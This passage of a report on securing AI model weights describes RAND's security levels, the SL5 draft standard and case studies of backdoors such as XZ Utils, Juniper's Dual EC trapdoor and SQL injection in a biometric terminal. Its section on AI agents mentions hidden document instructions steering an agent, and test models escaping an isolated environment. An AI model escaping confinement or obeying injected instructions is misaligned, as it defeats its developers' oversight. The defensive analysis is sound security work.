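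| SL2 | Servers only, no laptops; may include the whole development team | A hardware security key, used again after about 60 seconds | Guards, visitor logs, and ID readers at secure office areas | Initial |
| SL3 | Restricted software only; caps of 100, 50 and 20 people | Permissions that expire; devices must authenticate to join the network | Two locked doors or staffed checkpoints; hourly sweeps for intruders | Advanced |
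| SL4 | Special-purpose hardware; a physical limit on outgoing data | Strong random keys; automatic checks on every device | No one or two people can get in without further approval; no phones | Optimal |
| SL5 | An isolated network or sealed, tamperproof devices | No way to recover a lost key | Armed guards; nobody works alone | Optimal, as at SL4 |

At SL1, RAND asks only for the zero trust stage where CISA assumes an organization starts. SL2 goes much further by requiring a hardware key. An attacker who copied the researcher's session token could use it for about a minute before the system required the key, which he wouldn't have. But SL2 still lets the whole development team access the weights, and remote staff connect through a VPN.

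The largest change for researchers comes at SL3, where even authorized people can no longer read the weights directly. RAND gives three alternatives. The company can offer a few reviewed functions, such as one that takes text and returns the model's answer. It can let researchers run any code on a server that releases very little data. Or it can let them work freely in a room with no network connection, where nobody may bring in or take out storage devices.

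A reviewed function has to be hard to misuse as well as harmless in a single call. RAND gives the example of a function that returns one weight per call. One call reveals almost nothing, but an engineer could call the function for every weight and rebuild the model.

Up to 100 people may run their own code with limited output, up to 50 may use the isolated room, and up to 20 may copy the weights. Copying the full weights to a new data center also needs approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security. At least two people must approve any change to sensitive code, so an engineer can't rewrite the restrictions alone.

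RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) sets out a framework of 262 controls for reaching this level and defending against 31 highly feasible methods of attack. RAND adapted the controls from NIST's Special Publication 800-53, a general catalog of security controls. It designed the framework so that a company could introduce the controls in stages within six to 12 months.

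FedRAMP's *Identification and Authentication*, part of the US government's security program for cloud services, includes that catalog's basic rule on authentication. An organization must identify each user uniquely and link that identity to any program acting for the user. FedRAMP also requires multifactor login to resist phishing, as passkeys do. For physical entry, RAND's 2024 benchmark for SL3 requires two locked doors or staffed checkpoints on every path from a public space to the machines, along with monthly searches for unauthorized devices. None of the 2024 benchmarks mentions biometrics.

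### A visit to the weights at SL5

In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with AI companies and security specialists, published a first draft of rules for the top level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) focuses on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. The group wants AI companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to.

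Suppose the researcher's job requires her to work in the rooms that house the weights. The company assigns every position one of five sensitivity levels, and hers has the highest, SenL-5. She fills in a long disclosure form modeled on the one the US government uses for security clearances. The company interviews her and her references, screens her again every 13 months, and closely monitors her use of the systems. Her contract also restricts what she may do after she leaves.

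Private vetting is weaker than a government clearance because a company can check a person's answers only against sources it can legally use. A foreign intelligence service can prepare a false history that would survive a call to a former employer. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can ever be good enough at this level.

The draft places the weights in a "Red Zone", a sealed area built to an adapted version of the US government's rules for rooms that hold classified intelligence. The area has shielding against radio leaks and soundproofed walls. The draft bans wireless devices, cameras and microphones there, so phones stay outside.

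An authorized person enters through a mantrap, a vestibule with two interlocking doors. She authenticates with more than one factor while sensors check that nobody has followed her in. Another authorized person must be present whenever she is inside. Technicians, and even colleagues at SenL-4, need a SenL-5 escort the whole time, and the company logs what these visitors do.

The draft requires multifactor authentication at the door but not biometrics, so a badge and a PIN would be enough. A mantrap should stop two people from entering on one badge, but it won't stop a stranger who comes alone with the researcher's badge and PIN. Thiergart and colleagues are therefore only partly right that mantraps prevent credential sharing. The second person in the room may notice the impostor, but an iris or palm reader would catch most such strangers at the door, which is a good reason to add one.

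The draft is a partial list, and later versions will draw on other high-security rules, so the omission probably isn't a decision against biometrics. The draft mentions the Illinois biometric privacy law in an open question about monitoring employees. It is much more specific about authenticating AI chips. Each chip needs a key built in during manufacture and must prove its identity to other chips before they exchange data.

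### Two approvals and signed code

The researcher now wants to move a checkpoint to another site. The draft requires dual authorization for sensitive operations on the weights, so two people must approve the move, at least one of them at SenL-5. The draft gives the company two ways to enforce this. It could write the rule into its policy engine, though an administrator who controlled the engine could remove it, or it could split a cryptographic key between the two people.

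Suppose a 4-bit key, 1011, unlocks the checkpoint. The company picks 0110 at random as the researcher's share and gives her colleague 1101, which is the key XOR her share. It then destroys the original key. Together, the two can recover it by calculating 0110 XOR 1101. The researcher can't learn anything about the key from her share alone, because all 16 possible keys remain equally likely. An administrator who deletes the two-person rule would still need both shares to recover the key.

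The weights sit in isolated parts of the network called Weight Enclaves. The draft prohibits interactive coding there, so an insider can't write a program at a terminal next to the weights and run it. Code must first be tested and digitally signed, and the AI chips must reject anything unsigned. This protects the weights from programs written by insiders or intruders, as long as an intruder can't get his own code signed.

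Signed code can still leak weights if someone runs individually harmless operations in the wrong order, much like the function that returns one weight at a time. The chip could accept operations only in an approved sequence, or the company could approve larger blocks of code that it has checked as a whole. Thiergart and colleagues consider both promising, but today's commercial chips fall short. Nvidia's Blackwell, for example, relies on the computer's main processor for some of its protection, and Nvidia's security claims exclude physical attacks. Chip companies need years to add such features, so an AI developer can't wait until it discovers a threat to order them.

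The wider SL5 network has no connection to the outside world. It can include offices in other cities, joined by encrypted links that use equipment from two suppliers, but each office has to be a Red Zone too. Weight Enclaves may not have direct network links to each other. If a checkpoint is too big for the enclave's outgoing limit, someone has to carry it on an encrypted drive.

An isolated network still needs data from outside, such as training text and software. This data first goes to a separate staging area, where automated tools scan it for content designed to corrupt a model and people review what the tools flag. Thiergart and colleagues admit that nobody can yet do this screening reliably against a sophisticated attacker. Isolation is therefore better at preventing theft of the weights than at preventing sabotage.

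Finally, the company's chief security officer or site security manager certifies its Red Zones. The draft raises the question of whether self-certification provides meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. A company under pressure to open a new site has an incentive to approve its own Red Zones.

### Slowing the weights down

All these checks can fail at once. An intruder might have the researcher's badge, a good copy of her iris and a signed program. A physical limit on outgoing data would still slow him down, because it treats every user alike. The time he needs is:

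time = size of the file in bits / outgoing bits per second

One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so copying it at 10 gigabits per second takes 800 seconds. The last column is for a compressed copy that uses four bits per weight instead of 16.

| Outgoing limit | Full copy, 1 terabyte | Compressed copy, 250 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 33 minutes |
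| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 5.6 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 23 days |
| 12.7 kilobits per second | 20 years | 5 years |

The last row corresponds to RAND's example for SL4, in which the data leaving in a year may total no more than 5 percent of the weights' size. A limit of 1 megabit per second allows almost 80 times as much. That limit still gives the company weeks to notice a theft, but this helps only if someone is monitoring the transfers.

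A thief may not need a full-size copy of the weights. RAND notes that four-bit copies perform decently and that, for some models, a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. It therefore recommends setting data transfer limits as if the weights were at most a tenth of their real size. On that assumption, a limit of 1 megabit per second would protect a one-terabyte model for only nine days.

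A company needs to limit total output as well as each person's output, because individual limits can add up to a large share of the weights. RAND gives examples of both kinds of limit for SL3. One holds total output below 1 percent of the weights' size per year. The other allows up to 50 researcher accounts one gigabyte a month each, which adds up to 600 gigabytes a year, or 60 percent of a one-terabyte model. One dishonest researcher would need over eight years to remove a tenth of that model, but an intruder who controlled all 50 accounts could do it in two months.

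The limit also has to be physical, because an intruder who takes over an administrator's account can raise a limit set in software. RAND suggests cables that cannot carry more data than the limit allows. Complete mediation matters here too, because the cable's limit doesn't apply to someone who walks out with a one-terabyte drive.

Using a model as a chatbot needs little bandwidth. RAND estimates that a person can read about 100 bits per second, so even the 12.7-kilobit-per-second connection could serve about 127 people at once. Research can need far more. Thiergart and colleagues suggest processing data inside the enclave and sending out only the results, for instance by removing the model's written reasoning from its answers.

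The method depends on the weights being much larger than the useful output. RAND warns that it may stop working if much smaller models become dangerous. It also does almost nothing to protect algorithmic insights, because a page of 3,000 characters is only about 24,000 bits and would pass through the slowest connection in the table in two seconds. For these insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues instead recommend that companies limit where a complete insight is written down and share it only with people who need it.

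### The companies' own measures

In *Security*, a talk given before the draft appeared, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most leading AI companies were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3. A few might have had some SL4 measures, and some seemed much further behind. Her estimate was informal because the companies don't publish their levels. She also said weights were sometimes still on researchers' own machines, including laptops, which would break RAND's rule for SL2.

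A Financial Times report made OpenAI's measures public in July 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security to prevent rivals from copying its advanced AI models*, the company had introduced biometric access controls and stricter entry rules at its data centers. It also kept internal systems offline unless someone explicitly approved an internet connection. Under a practice called "information tenting", employees could work only on projects they were cleared for. Those working on the model later released as o1 could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access.

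These are largely the same kinds of control that RAND recommends, but the account doesn't give the biometric system's error rates, mention any test against fakes, or describe the alternative for employees the system can't recognize. The tenting is also somewhat hard to reconcile with the shared code repository that Reuters' sources described in November 2026, unless the tenting covered only OpenAI's most sensitive work.

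Companies have also helped to write the rules, though helping doesn't commit a company to following them. The SL5 draft's acknowledgments include OpenAI's chief information security officer (CISO), Anthropic's deputy CISO and a former Google DeepMind security chief, and note that contributors don't necessarily endorse all of the draft.

A data center's existing security certificate is a poor substitute for such rules. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* describes current standards as effective for the environments they were designed for, but says they do not yet define model weights, checkpoints and training runs as critical data. A certified data center may therefore have strong physical security but no rule about who can copy a checkpoint.

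### Requests from AI agents

Many requests for code and data now come from AI agents. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that Claude writes over 80 percent of Anthropic's internal code. The share of OpenAI's computing power used to write internal AI code grew a hundredfold in six months.

An agent has no iris or fingerprint to scan. The easiest solution is to let it use a researcher's session, but then it has all her permissions and the log shows only her name. If a file goes missing, the company can't tell whether she or the agent opened it.

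Each agent therefore needs its own cryptographic key and a record of the employee it works for, in line with the rule in NIST's catalog. Its permissions should cover only what the task requires and never exceed the employee's. Suppose a researcher can load checkpoints from three projects and asks an agent to summarize last week's test results from one of them. The agent needs read access to those results for perhaps an hour. It doesn't need access to any checkpoints, and it should not be able to register new keys or give another agent broader access.

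A valid signature from the agent's key shows which agent made a request, but not why. Someone could have hidden instructions in a document that the agent read, and the agent would sign the resulting request like any other. Narrow permissions limit the damage, since the agent can't hand over a checkpoint it isn't allowed to open.

Limits designed for people are also harder to apply to agents, which might open thousands of files in an afternoon as part of their normal work. If every agent received RAND's allowance of one gigabyte a month, 1,000 agents could remove a terabyte a month. The company should count agents' output against the allowance of the employee who runs them. An agent also should not count as the second person in a two-person rule, because the employee would then control both approvals.

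Asking a user to approve every request with her security key would be safer in theory, but after 200 prompts in a day she would probably approve them without reading. The SL5 draft instead confines AI agents. They may run research experiments without full human review of the code, but only in closed environments with few privileges, outside the Weight Enclaves. The most capable model could stay in an enclave and send out a general plan for a weaker model to carry out.

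Confinement can also fail. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment. Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developer did not intend, as a kind of insider threat. Many defenses against foreign states would also help against such a model, but the first draft includes no defenses designed specifically for one.

### How many people, and at what cost

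RAND's experts mostly agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2. At the higher levels, they argued most about measures that would hurt productivity, collaboration and company culture. Some insisted that the weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens. Others considered such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified.

The case for giving only a few people access is partly arithmetic. Suppose each person with access has a 0.1 percent chance per year of helping a thief, through bribery, threats or carelessness. This figure is invented, and the calculation assumes that one person helping doesn't change the chance that another will. The middle column uses the same formula as for a stranger's repeated attempts at a biometric reader. The last column gives the chance that at least two people help, which is what a thief would need under a two-person rule.

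| People with access | At least one helps a thief | At least two do |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.0% | 0.02% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 26% |

Cutting access from 1,000 people to 100 greatly reduces the risk. But in this example, 100 people under a two-person rule pose less risk than 20 who can each act alone. This supports a compromise that RAND favors, in which more people keep access but only through restricted software. The example somewhat overstates the benefit of the two-person rule, because an intelligence service that has recruited one employee may use her to find a second. Still, both would have to be able to approve the same operation.

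The experts argued just as heatedly about limits on outgoing data. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. Their experiences may differ because they do different kinds of work. Someone who runs a chatbot sends out short texts, while someone who studies a model's internal workings may need huge amounts of data from inside it. RAND acknowledges that popular tools for debugging and for this kind of research give full access to the weights and so would not meet the SL3 rules.

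In her 2025 talk, Thiergart warned that the extreme compartmentalization of secret government programs would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. She also said that US clearances took too long, that much of the technical staff were not US citizens, and that few engineers would move to a data center in the desert. The 2026 draft makes some concessions by letting researchers work from a secure office in a city such as San Francisco and try out new code quickly outside the Weight Enclaves. But the limit on data leaving each enclave may make it impossible to train one model across several sites, and the draft does not solve this problem.

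Speed is also harmful if it leads to theft. Nobody in this debate has published a measurement of how much research time the controls would take up or how many thefts they would prevent. For now, a company can start with sound basic infrastructure and, as the technology matures, add confidential computing, which keeps data protected inside the chip while the chip uses it. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed on both measures.

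The strictest controls are easier to accept for a finished model than for one still in development. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes data centers that only run models and use links whose hardware allows data to travel in only one direction. RAND believes companies could build these centers with proven technology, but the centers' fixed software and limited connections make them unsuitable for general use. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

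## How a designer's backdoor defeats an access control

The people who design, build and maintain a company's access controls are well placed to add a way around them.

### A promise about every path

An access control promises that nobody reaches the resource unless the policy allows it. This is a claim about every path to the resource, including side doors, maintenance ports and backup copies. The error rate of an iris camera describes only one of those paths. The argument against backdoors has three steps:

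1. The promise holds only if every path leads through a check that applies the owner's policy.
2. A backdoor is a path that avoids the check, or a secret exception inside it.
3. The promise is therefore false for any system that has a backdoor.

The accuracy of the check does not appear in any of these steps, so improving it cannot rescue the promise.

The reasoning dates from the early days of shared computers, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to use the same machine. A panel of specialists studied how to keep a malicious user away from other people's files. Its report, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), recommended a reference monitor, which compares every request by a user or program with a list of what that user or program may do. A zero trust gateway does much the same job today. Anderson required that nobody be able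 to tamper with the monitor, that it run on every request, and that it be small enough to analyze and test completely. By 1975 the requirement to run on every request was known as complete mediation. It applies during startup, repairs and recovery as well as normal use.

The computers of the time did not meet these requirements. On one Honeywell system, the hardware kept each program inside its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that protection turned off. The operating system and its supporting software had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely.

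Anderson also warned about "trap doors", an older name for backdoors. Someone at the manufacturer could insert one, and a malicious user could later activate it to suspend the security controls. As long as the manufacturer maintained the software outside the Air Force's control, nobody could certify that it had no trap doors. The study therefore called for people with security clearances to write the security functions in a secure environment, using compilers (programs that translate source code into machine code) that were also free of trap doors.

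Normal use rarely reveals an extra way in. If the iris camera wrongly refuses the researcher, she complains and someone fixes it, but nobody has a reason to complain about a hidden password that also opens the door.

### An accurate reader beside a maintenance code

Suppose a laboratory's iris reader has an FMR of 1 in 10,000. The keypad beside it also accepts a fixed maintenance code, which 50 of the vendor's technicians know. A different stranger tries the reader each day. Each technician has a 1 percent chance per year of leaking or misusing the code. These figures are invented, and the calculation treats the events as independent.

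The chance that the reader accepts at least one stranger in a year is 1 − 0.9999^365, or 3.6 percent. The chance that at least one technician leaks or misuses the code is 1 − 0.99^50, or 39.5 percent. The table gives the chance that an unauthorized person can get in by either route.

| Reader's FMR | With the maintenance code | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 41.7% | 3.6% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 39.5% | 0.04% |

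Making the reader 100 times as accurate lowers the yearly risk by about two percentage points, while removing the code lowers it by 38 points. An intruder who has the code also gets in every time, and the log may record only that someone used it, which leaves 50 suspects.

### Backdoors, bugs and leftovers

Whether the maintenance code is a backdoor depends on who knows about it and why it is there. It is a backdoor if the vendor hid it from the laboratory, and a documented override if the manual describes it and the laboratory can turn it off. The risk in the table is the same either way, but a laboratory that knows about the code can change it, restrict it or have a guard watch the keypad.

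| | Did someone intend it as a way in? | Does the owner know about it? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | Yes | Usually not | A vendor hides a master password in a door controller |
| Bug | No | Not until someone finds it | An overlong message makes the controller open the door |
| Forgotten test account | Only during testing | Usually not | An engineer's factory login still works after delivery |
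| Documented override | Yes | Yes | A supervisor can open the door in an emergency and must record the reason |

A forgotten account becomes a backdoor if someone who could have it removed learns of it and leaves it there for later use. Intent is hard to prove, partly because that decision does not change the code and partly because a careful designer will make a backdoor look like an ordinary mistake. Evidence of intent usually comes from outside the code, such as memos, payments or a programmer's other contributions. A company can close the hole without settling whether it was deliberate, but it needs some answer before it decides whether to keep buying from the same supplier.

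Bugs also break complete mediation, and every large system has bugs, so in practice a company can only make unauthorized access difficult and expensive. A backdoor is worse than a comparable bug in one respect, because at least one person knows about it from the start and can design it to survive the tests that find bugs. Anyone who knows the secret may be able to get in with almost no effort, even if the control works well against everyone else.

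### Hidden passwords and compromised makers

The simplest backdoor is a fixed credential built into the product. In December 2015, Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, announced that it had found unauthorized code in ScreenOS, the software of its NetScreen firewalls. Part of that code was a password that gave administrator access to any affected device. Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021) reports that intruders added the password in 2014 and disguised it as debugging code. That date is probably wrong, because *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, a study of the software, traces the password to before a version released in April 2013. Choosing a strong administrator password, or changing it often, did not affect the hidden one. Using the hidden password left a small record, but Juniper warned that a skilled intruder could delete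 it.

A customer has even less protection if the maker is working for the attacker. The Swiss company Crypto AG sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries. In February 2020 the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed that the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service had secretly bought the company in 1970 and rigged its machines so that the agencies could read customers' messages. Encryption is a form of access control, since only someone with the key is supposed to read the message. Crypto AG's customers could not have protected their messages by guarding their keys or by asking the company for a security update.

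### A planted change in shared software

An attacker can also join a project that makers depend on. XZ Utils is a free compression program that many Linux systems include, and one volunteer had maintained it since 2009. In October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing small improvements. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) counts over 500 patches by Jia Tan across several projects. Other accounts, probably sock puppets, pressured the maintainer. Jia Tan got permission to change the code in 2022 and built a first release in March 2023.

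The eventual target was OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to servers remotely. OpenSSH does not use XZ Utils itself, but several Linux distributions had modified OpenSSH to report its status to systemd, the program that manages services, and this change made it load the XZ compression code. Compromising a neglected compression project was presumably easier than compromising OpenSSH.

In early 2024 Jia Tan hid most of the malicious code in two files that looked like test samples for the compression software. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) explains that the line that triggered the extraction of that code was in the packaged releases but not in the project's public source code.

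On an affected server, the code replaced a function that checks RSA signatures during login, the same kind of check a server makes on an RSA passkey. *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) reports that someone with the attacker's private key could run commands before logging in, or log in with any password. According to Securelist, the research site of the security company Kaspersky, the backdoor also hid its connections from the log.

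Everyone else got the normal check. As the Linux news site LWN points out, this makes a backdoored server nearly impossible to identify from outside. A tester could try a billion wrong keys without recording a single false accept, because error testing measures how the system handles strangers, and the backdoor didn't change that.

Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor because logins used too much computing power. Rejected logins took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3, largely because the backdoor was searching through memory for the function it was designed to replace. He published his findings on March 29, 2024, when the affected versions had mostly reached only test releases of Linux. With a faster search, the backdoor might have reached many working servers.

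In June 2023 another programmer added a feature to XZ Utils that lets software choose between versions of a function when it starts, for a small gain in speed. The backdoor later depended on that feature. The programmer made few other contributions and then stopped, and Przymus and Durieux could not determine whether the patch was a good-faith improvement or part of the attack.

### Flaws in a biometric terminal

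In June 2024, Kaspersky (2024) announced 24 vulnerabilities in a biometric terminal from the Chinese manufacturer ZKTeco. It had reported them to ZKTeco before publishing them. The terminal recognizes faces and also accepts passwords, electronic passes and QR codes. Other brands sell versions of it.

The easiest way in was through the QR codes. The terminal put the text of each code directly into a database query, such as a request for the user whose code is X. If X contains a quotation mark followed by a condition that is always true, the database can return a user even though no code matches. This is called SQL injection, after the language of the queries. In Securelist's *QR code SQL injection and other vulnerabilities in a popular biometric terminal*, the researchers showed the camera such a code and the terminal accepted them as a valid user. Even flawless face recognition would not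 have prevented this, because the attack did not require a face. GCVE's *CVE-2023-3938* (2024), an entry in a public list of vulnerabilities, states that an attacker could pass as any user in the device's database.

The terminal's other problems included features that someone had evidently built on purpose. The table's last column is a judgment based on how each one works. Securelist does not accuse ZKTeco of planting any of them.

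| Finding | What an attacker could do | Probable origin |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in "zkteco" account, whose password the researchers recovered | Log in over the network and read some sensitive system files | Design leftover |
| Control protocol with no password by default | Send the terminal commands | Unsafe design choice |
| A SHELL command | Run any command, after making the terminal connect to his server | Design leftover |
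| 6 SQL injection flaws | Manipulate database queries, for example to pass as a user | Bugs |
| 7 buffer overflows | Run his own code by sending more data than the terminal has room for | Bugs |
| 5 command injection flaws | Hide system commands in other input, such as a picture's file name | Bugs |
| 4 file-writing and 2 file-reading flaws | Replace or copy files, including stored password hashes | Bugs |

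Turning on the protocol's password would not have helped much, because it is a number no higher than 999,999. At an assumed 100 guesses per second, an attacker could try every possible password in under three hours. All of the terminal's services also ran with the highest privileges, so an attacker who took over one controlled the whole device.

The number of similar bugs suggests carelessness, and many of them came from one error in shared database code. The SHELL command is harder to judge, because a manufacturer could want it for remote repairs and a spy could use it just as well. A laboratory that bought this terminal would have had to keep it off any network an attacker could reach, and even then someone at the door could have attacked it with a malicious QR code.

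### The trapdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG

A designer can also hide a backdoor in the mathematics, where it doesn't look like a password or a bug. Encryption keys, passkeys and login challenges are all generated from random numbers. If an attacker can predict those numbers, he can calculate the researcher's private key without stealing her phone.

Computers usually use a pseudorandom generator to turn a small amount of true randomness into many numbers. The generator keeps a secret internal state, which it uses at each step to produce an output and a new state. Some outputs become public, such as the challenge in a login, while others become secret keys. This is safe only if nobody can work out the state from an output, because anyone who knows the state can calculate every later output.

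Dual_EC_DRBG, or Dual EC, is a generator that NIST made a standard in June 2006. It uses an elliptic curve, a set of points (x, y) that satisfy a certain equation, together with a rule for adding two points to get a third. Adding *s* copies of a point Q together gives *s*Q. This is quick to calculate, but for the large curves in real use there is no publicly known practical way to recover *s* from *s*Q.

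The standard gives two fixed public points, P and Q. When the state is *s*, with x( ) meaning the first coordinate of a point, the generator calculates:

output *r* = x(*s*Q)

next state = x(*s*P)

Now suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number *d* such that P = *d*Q. He sees the output *r* and uses the curve's equation to find the point R = *s*Q. There are two possible values of y, but both lead to the same result. He then multiplies R by *d*:

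*d*R = *d*(*s*Q) = *s*(*d*Q) = *s*P

The first coordinate of *s*P is the generator's next state. He never learns *s*, but he doesn't need it.

This works on a tiny curve, y² = x³ + 2x + 2, where every number is replaced by its remainder after division by 17. Let Q be (5, 1) and *d* be 3, so P is 3Q, or (10, 6). If the state is 2, the generator calculates 2Q = (6, 3) and outputs 6. From the 6, the attacker finds that (6, 3) is on the curve, since 3² is 9 and 6³ + 2 × 6 + 2 is 230, which also leaves a remainder of 9. He triples the point and gets (16, 13). The generator gets its next state from 2P, which is the same point, so the attacker knows that state is 16. He can now calculate the next output, x(16Q) = 10, before the generator produces it.

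In the usual version of Dual EC, the state has 256 bits, and the generator removes the first 16 bits of each output. The attacker has to try all 2^16, or 65,536, possible values for the missing bits and check which one correctly predicts later output. Without *d*, he would have to solve a problem that much of elliptic-curve cryptography depends on being hard.

A public procedure for choosing Q could have made it very hard for anyone to know *d*. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) reproduces an email exchange from October 2004 in which John Kelsey of NIST asked where Q came from. Don Johnson, who had presented the generator at a NIST workshop, replied that Q was in essence the public key for a random private key. He added that the NSA, which had supplied the design, had rejected another way of generating Q and had not allowed him to discuss that idea publicly. NIST later published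 instructions for choosing one's own points, but products that used such points could not get the certification the US government requires.

Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, publicly described the possible backdoor in August 2007. NIST kept the standard, writing that it had "no evidence that anyone has, or will ever have" the secret numbers. In September 2013, newspapers reported on classified NSA memos, leaked by former contractor Edward Snowden, that appeared to confirm the agency had engineered the weakness. Reuters then reported that the NSA had paid RSA Security $10 million in a deal that made Dual EC the default generator in one of RSA's products. NIST withdrew its support.

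Richard George, a former NSA technical director, gave a more innocent account in May 2014. He said that the agency wanted the generator for its own use, that he had expected nobody else to choose something so slow, and that others could pick their own points. He also said that nobody had met his challenge to generate new points and carry out the attack in real life. But a team that included Bernstein and colleagues had posted such a demonstration in April. The real *d* is not public, so they put points with a known *d* into existing software. On a small cluster of computers, recovering the state from a single encrypted connection took at most 2.4 seconds with one version of RSA Security's product and up to 64 minutes with another. The certification rule also undercuts George's claim that others could choose their own points.

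Nobody has published *d* or proof that the NSA kept it, but the memos, the emails and the payment make it hard to believe the weakness was accidental.

### How someone else took over Juniper's generator

Juniper added Dual EC to its NetScreen firewalls in October 2008. In 2016 the company told a researcher that adding it was a "customer requirement", according to a Reuters report quoted in Schneier's *The NSA is Refusing to Disclose its Policy on Backdooring Commercial Products*. A former senior US intelligence official and three Juniper employees told Bloomberg that the customer was the Department of Defense, and that Juniper's engineers already knew some experts suspected Dual EC had a backdoor.

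The firewalls also ran customers' VPNs. At the start of each connection, the firewall sent a nonce, a random number used only once, and generated a secret number from which the two sides derived their encryption keys. An attacker who could work out the secret number from the public nonce could read the traffic.

Juniper said it had taken two precautions, replacing the standard *Q* with one of its own and passing Dual EC's output through a second generator before anyone saw it. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* shows that the second generator never ran in the default configuration. Its loop was supposed to repeat until a counter reached 32, but another part of the program had already set the counter to 32. Several other changes in the same 2008 release also helped anyone who knew *d*.

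| Change in 2008 | Benefit to someone who knows *d* |
|---|---|
| The second generator's loop never runs | Raw Dual EC output goes out over the network |
| Dual EC runs at every request instead of the second generator being refreshed once in 10,000 | Every nonce comes from Dual EC |
| Nonces grow from 20 bytes to 32 | He has to guess 16 missing bits instead of 96 |
| The firewall prepares nonces in advance, usually before the secret numbers | He can often break a connection after seeing only that connection |

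The order of generation matters because the attacker can run the generator forward but not backward. The nonce's length matters even more, because 30 bytes of one output leave him 65,536 candidates to try, while 20 bytes would leave about 8 × 10^28, which is far too many.

As far as the researchers could tell, Juniper's own engineers made these changes. Each change could be innocent, and several experienced researchers missed the bug in the loop even though they knew there was probably one there. Together the changes look suspicious, but the software alone is not enough to determine what the engineers intended. Juniper has never explained how it chose its Q, so it is also unknown whether anyone had the matching *d*.

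In 2012 hackers replaced Juniper's Q with another point, presumably one whose *d* they knew. Bloomberg reports that they stole the ScreenOS source code from an engineer's computer, then came back and altered the code on a server that prepared new versions for customers. They also changed the expected answer in the generator's self-test so that the test still passed. Juniper then distributed the altered software to its customers in official releases.

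The change was tiny because the rest of the mechanism was already in place. To someone without *d*, the output from the new Q looks as random as the output from the old one, so no test of the output could have revealed the switch. In 2013, after the newspaper reports about the NSA, Juniper assured customers that it used its own Q and a second generator. By then the software contained the intruder's Q, and the second generator had been unused for five years.

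To confirm that the attack worked, the researchers bought a NetScreen device and installed a Q whose *d* they knew. They then decrypted three kinds of VPN connection, each from its own recorded traffic. Some configurations would have resisted the attack, including an older type of connection protected by a strong shared password. Juniper warned customers that there was no way to detect whether anyone had decrypted their traffic.

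Bloomberg attributes the 2012 change to APT 5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, citing two people involved in Juniper's investigation and an internal document. China's foreign ministry objected to attributing attacks without conclusive evidence. Juniper blamed an unnamed "sophisticated nation-state hacking unit" in a 2020 letter, and CyberScoop notes that nobody has publicly confirmed who was responsible.

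Juniper's first repair restored its earlier Q and left Dual EC in place. That shut out the intruder, but anyone who knew the *d* for the earlier Q could again read the traffic. Juniper removed Dual EC in 2016. Whoever builds a backdoor for one party therefore has to worry that someone else will steal the secret or replace it. The same risks apply to access that governments require by law.

### Which backdoors zero trust can contain

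Zero trust assumes that an intruder may already control part of the network, so it can limit the damage from some backdoors. Suppose the door terminal at a laboratory has a hidden administrator account. An intruder who uses it can open the door and take over the terminal, but if the terminal is in its own network segment, a gateway separates it from the server that holds the model weights. The computers inside the laboratory also require their own logins.

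A backdoor like the one in XZ Utils is less useful if a gateway hides the server, because the attacker can't send his special login to the server if the gateway refuses his connection. But an attacker who already controls another machine in the same segment can still take over the server.

These limits depend on gateways and decisions that the attacker does not control, so they may not hold if the backdoor is in the zero trust system itself.

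| Where the backdoor is | What happens to a request for a checkpoint |
|---|---|
| Identity provider, the service that confirms who is logging in | It vouches for the attacker as the researcher, and the policy engine applies the right rules to false evidence |
| Policy engine | It approves the request whatever the evidence says |
| Policy administrator | It opens a connection that the policy engine refused |
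| Gateway software | The gateway lets the attacker through without asking for a decision |

An attacker with a false identity may still fail a separate check of his laptop, but a backdoored policy engine can ignore the result of that check. Dividing the network into smaller segments doesn't help if the same engine decides who can enter all of them. If every gateway runs the same software, one backdoor in that software can open every segment. The backdoor in Juniper's firewalls shows that this risk is real, since a firewall is an enforcement point.

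The altered Q also let the attacker avoid the access decision. He could record encrypted traffic as it crossed the internet and decrypt it on his own computer, without sending a request for the policy engine to evaluate. Zero trust recommends securing all communication, including connections inside the VPN. A company that encrypts each of those connections a second time would still be protected, provided that the second layer does not use the same generator.

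A control that works independently of the policy engine can help when the engine is compromised. If two employees each hold one share of a split key, a backdoored engine can approve the transfer of a checkpoint but can't decrypt the checkpoint. Splitting the key still relies on a random number generator, however. If that generator is backdoored and an attacker can predict one employee's share, the attacker needs to steal only the other.

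## Deliberate access for emergencies, vendors and governments

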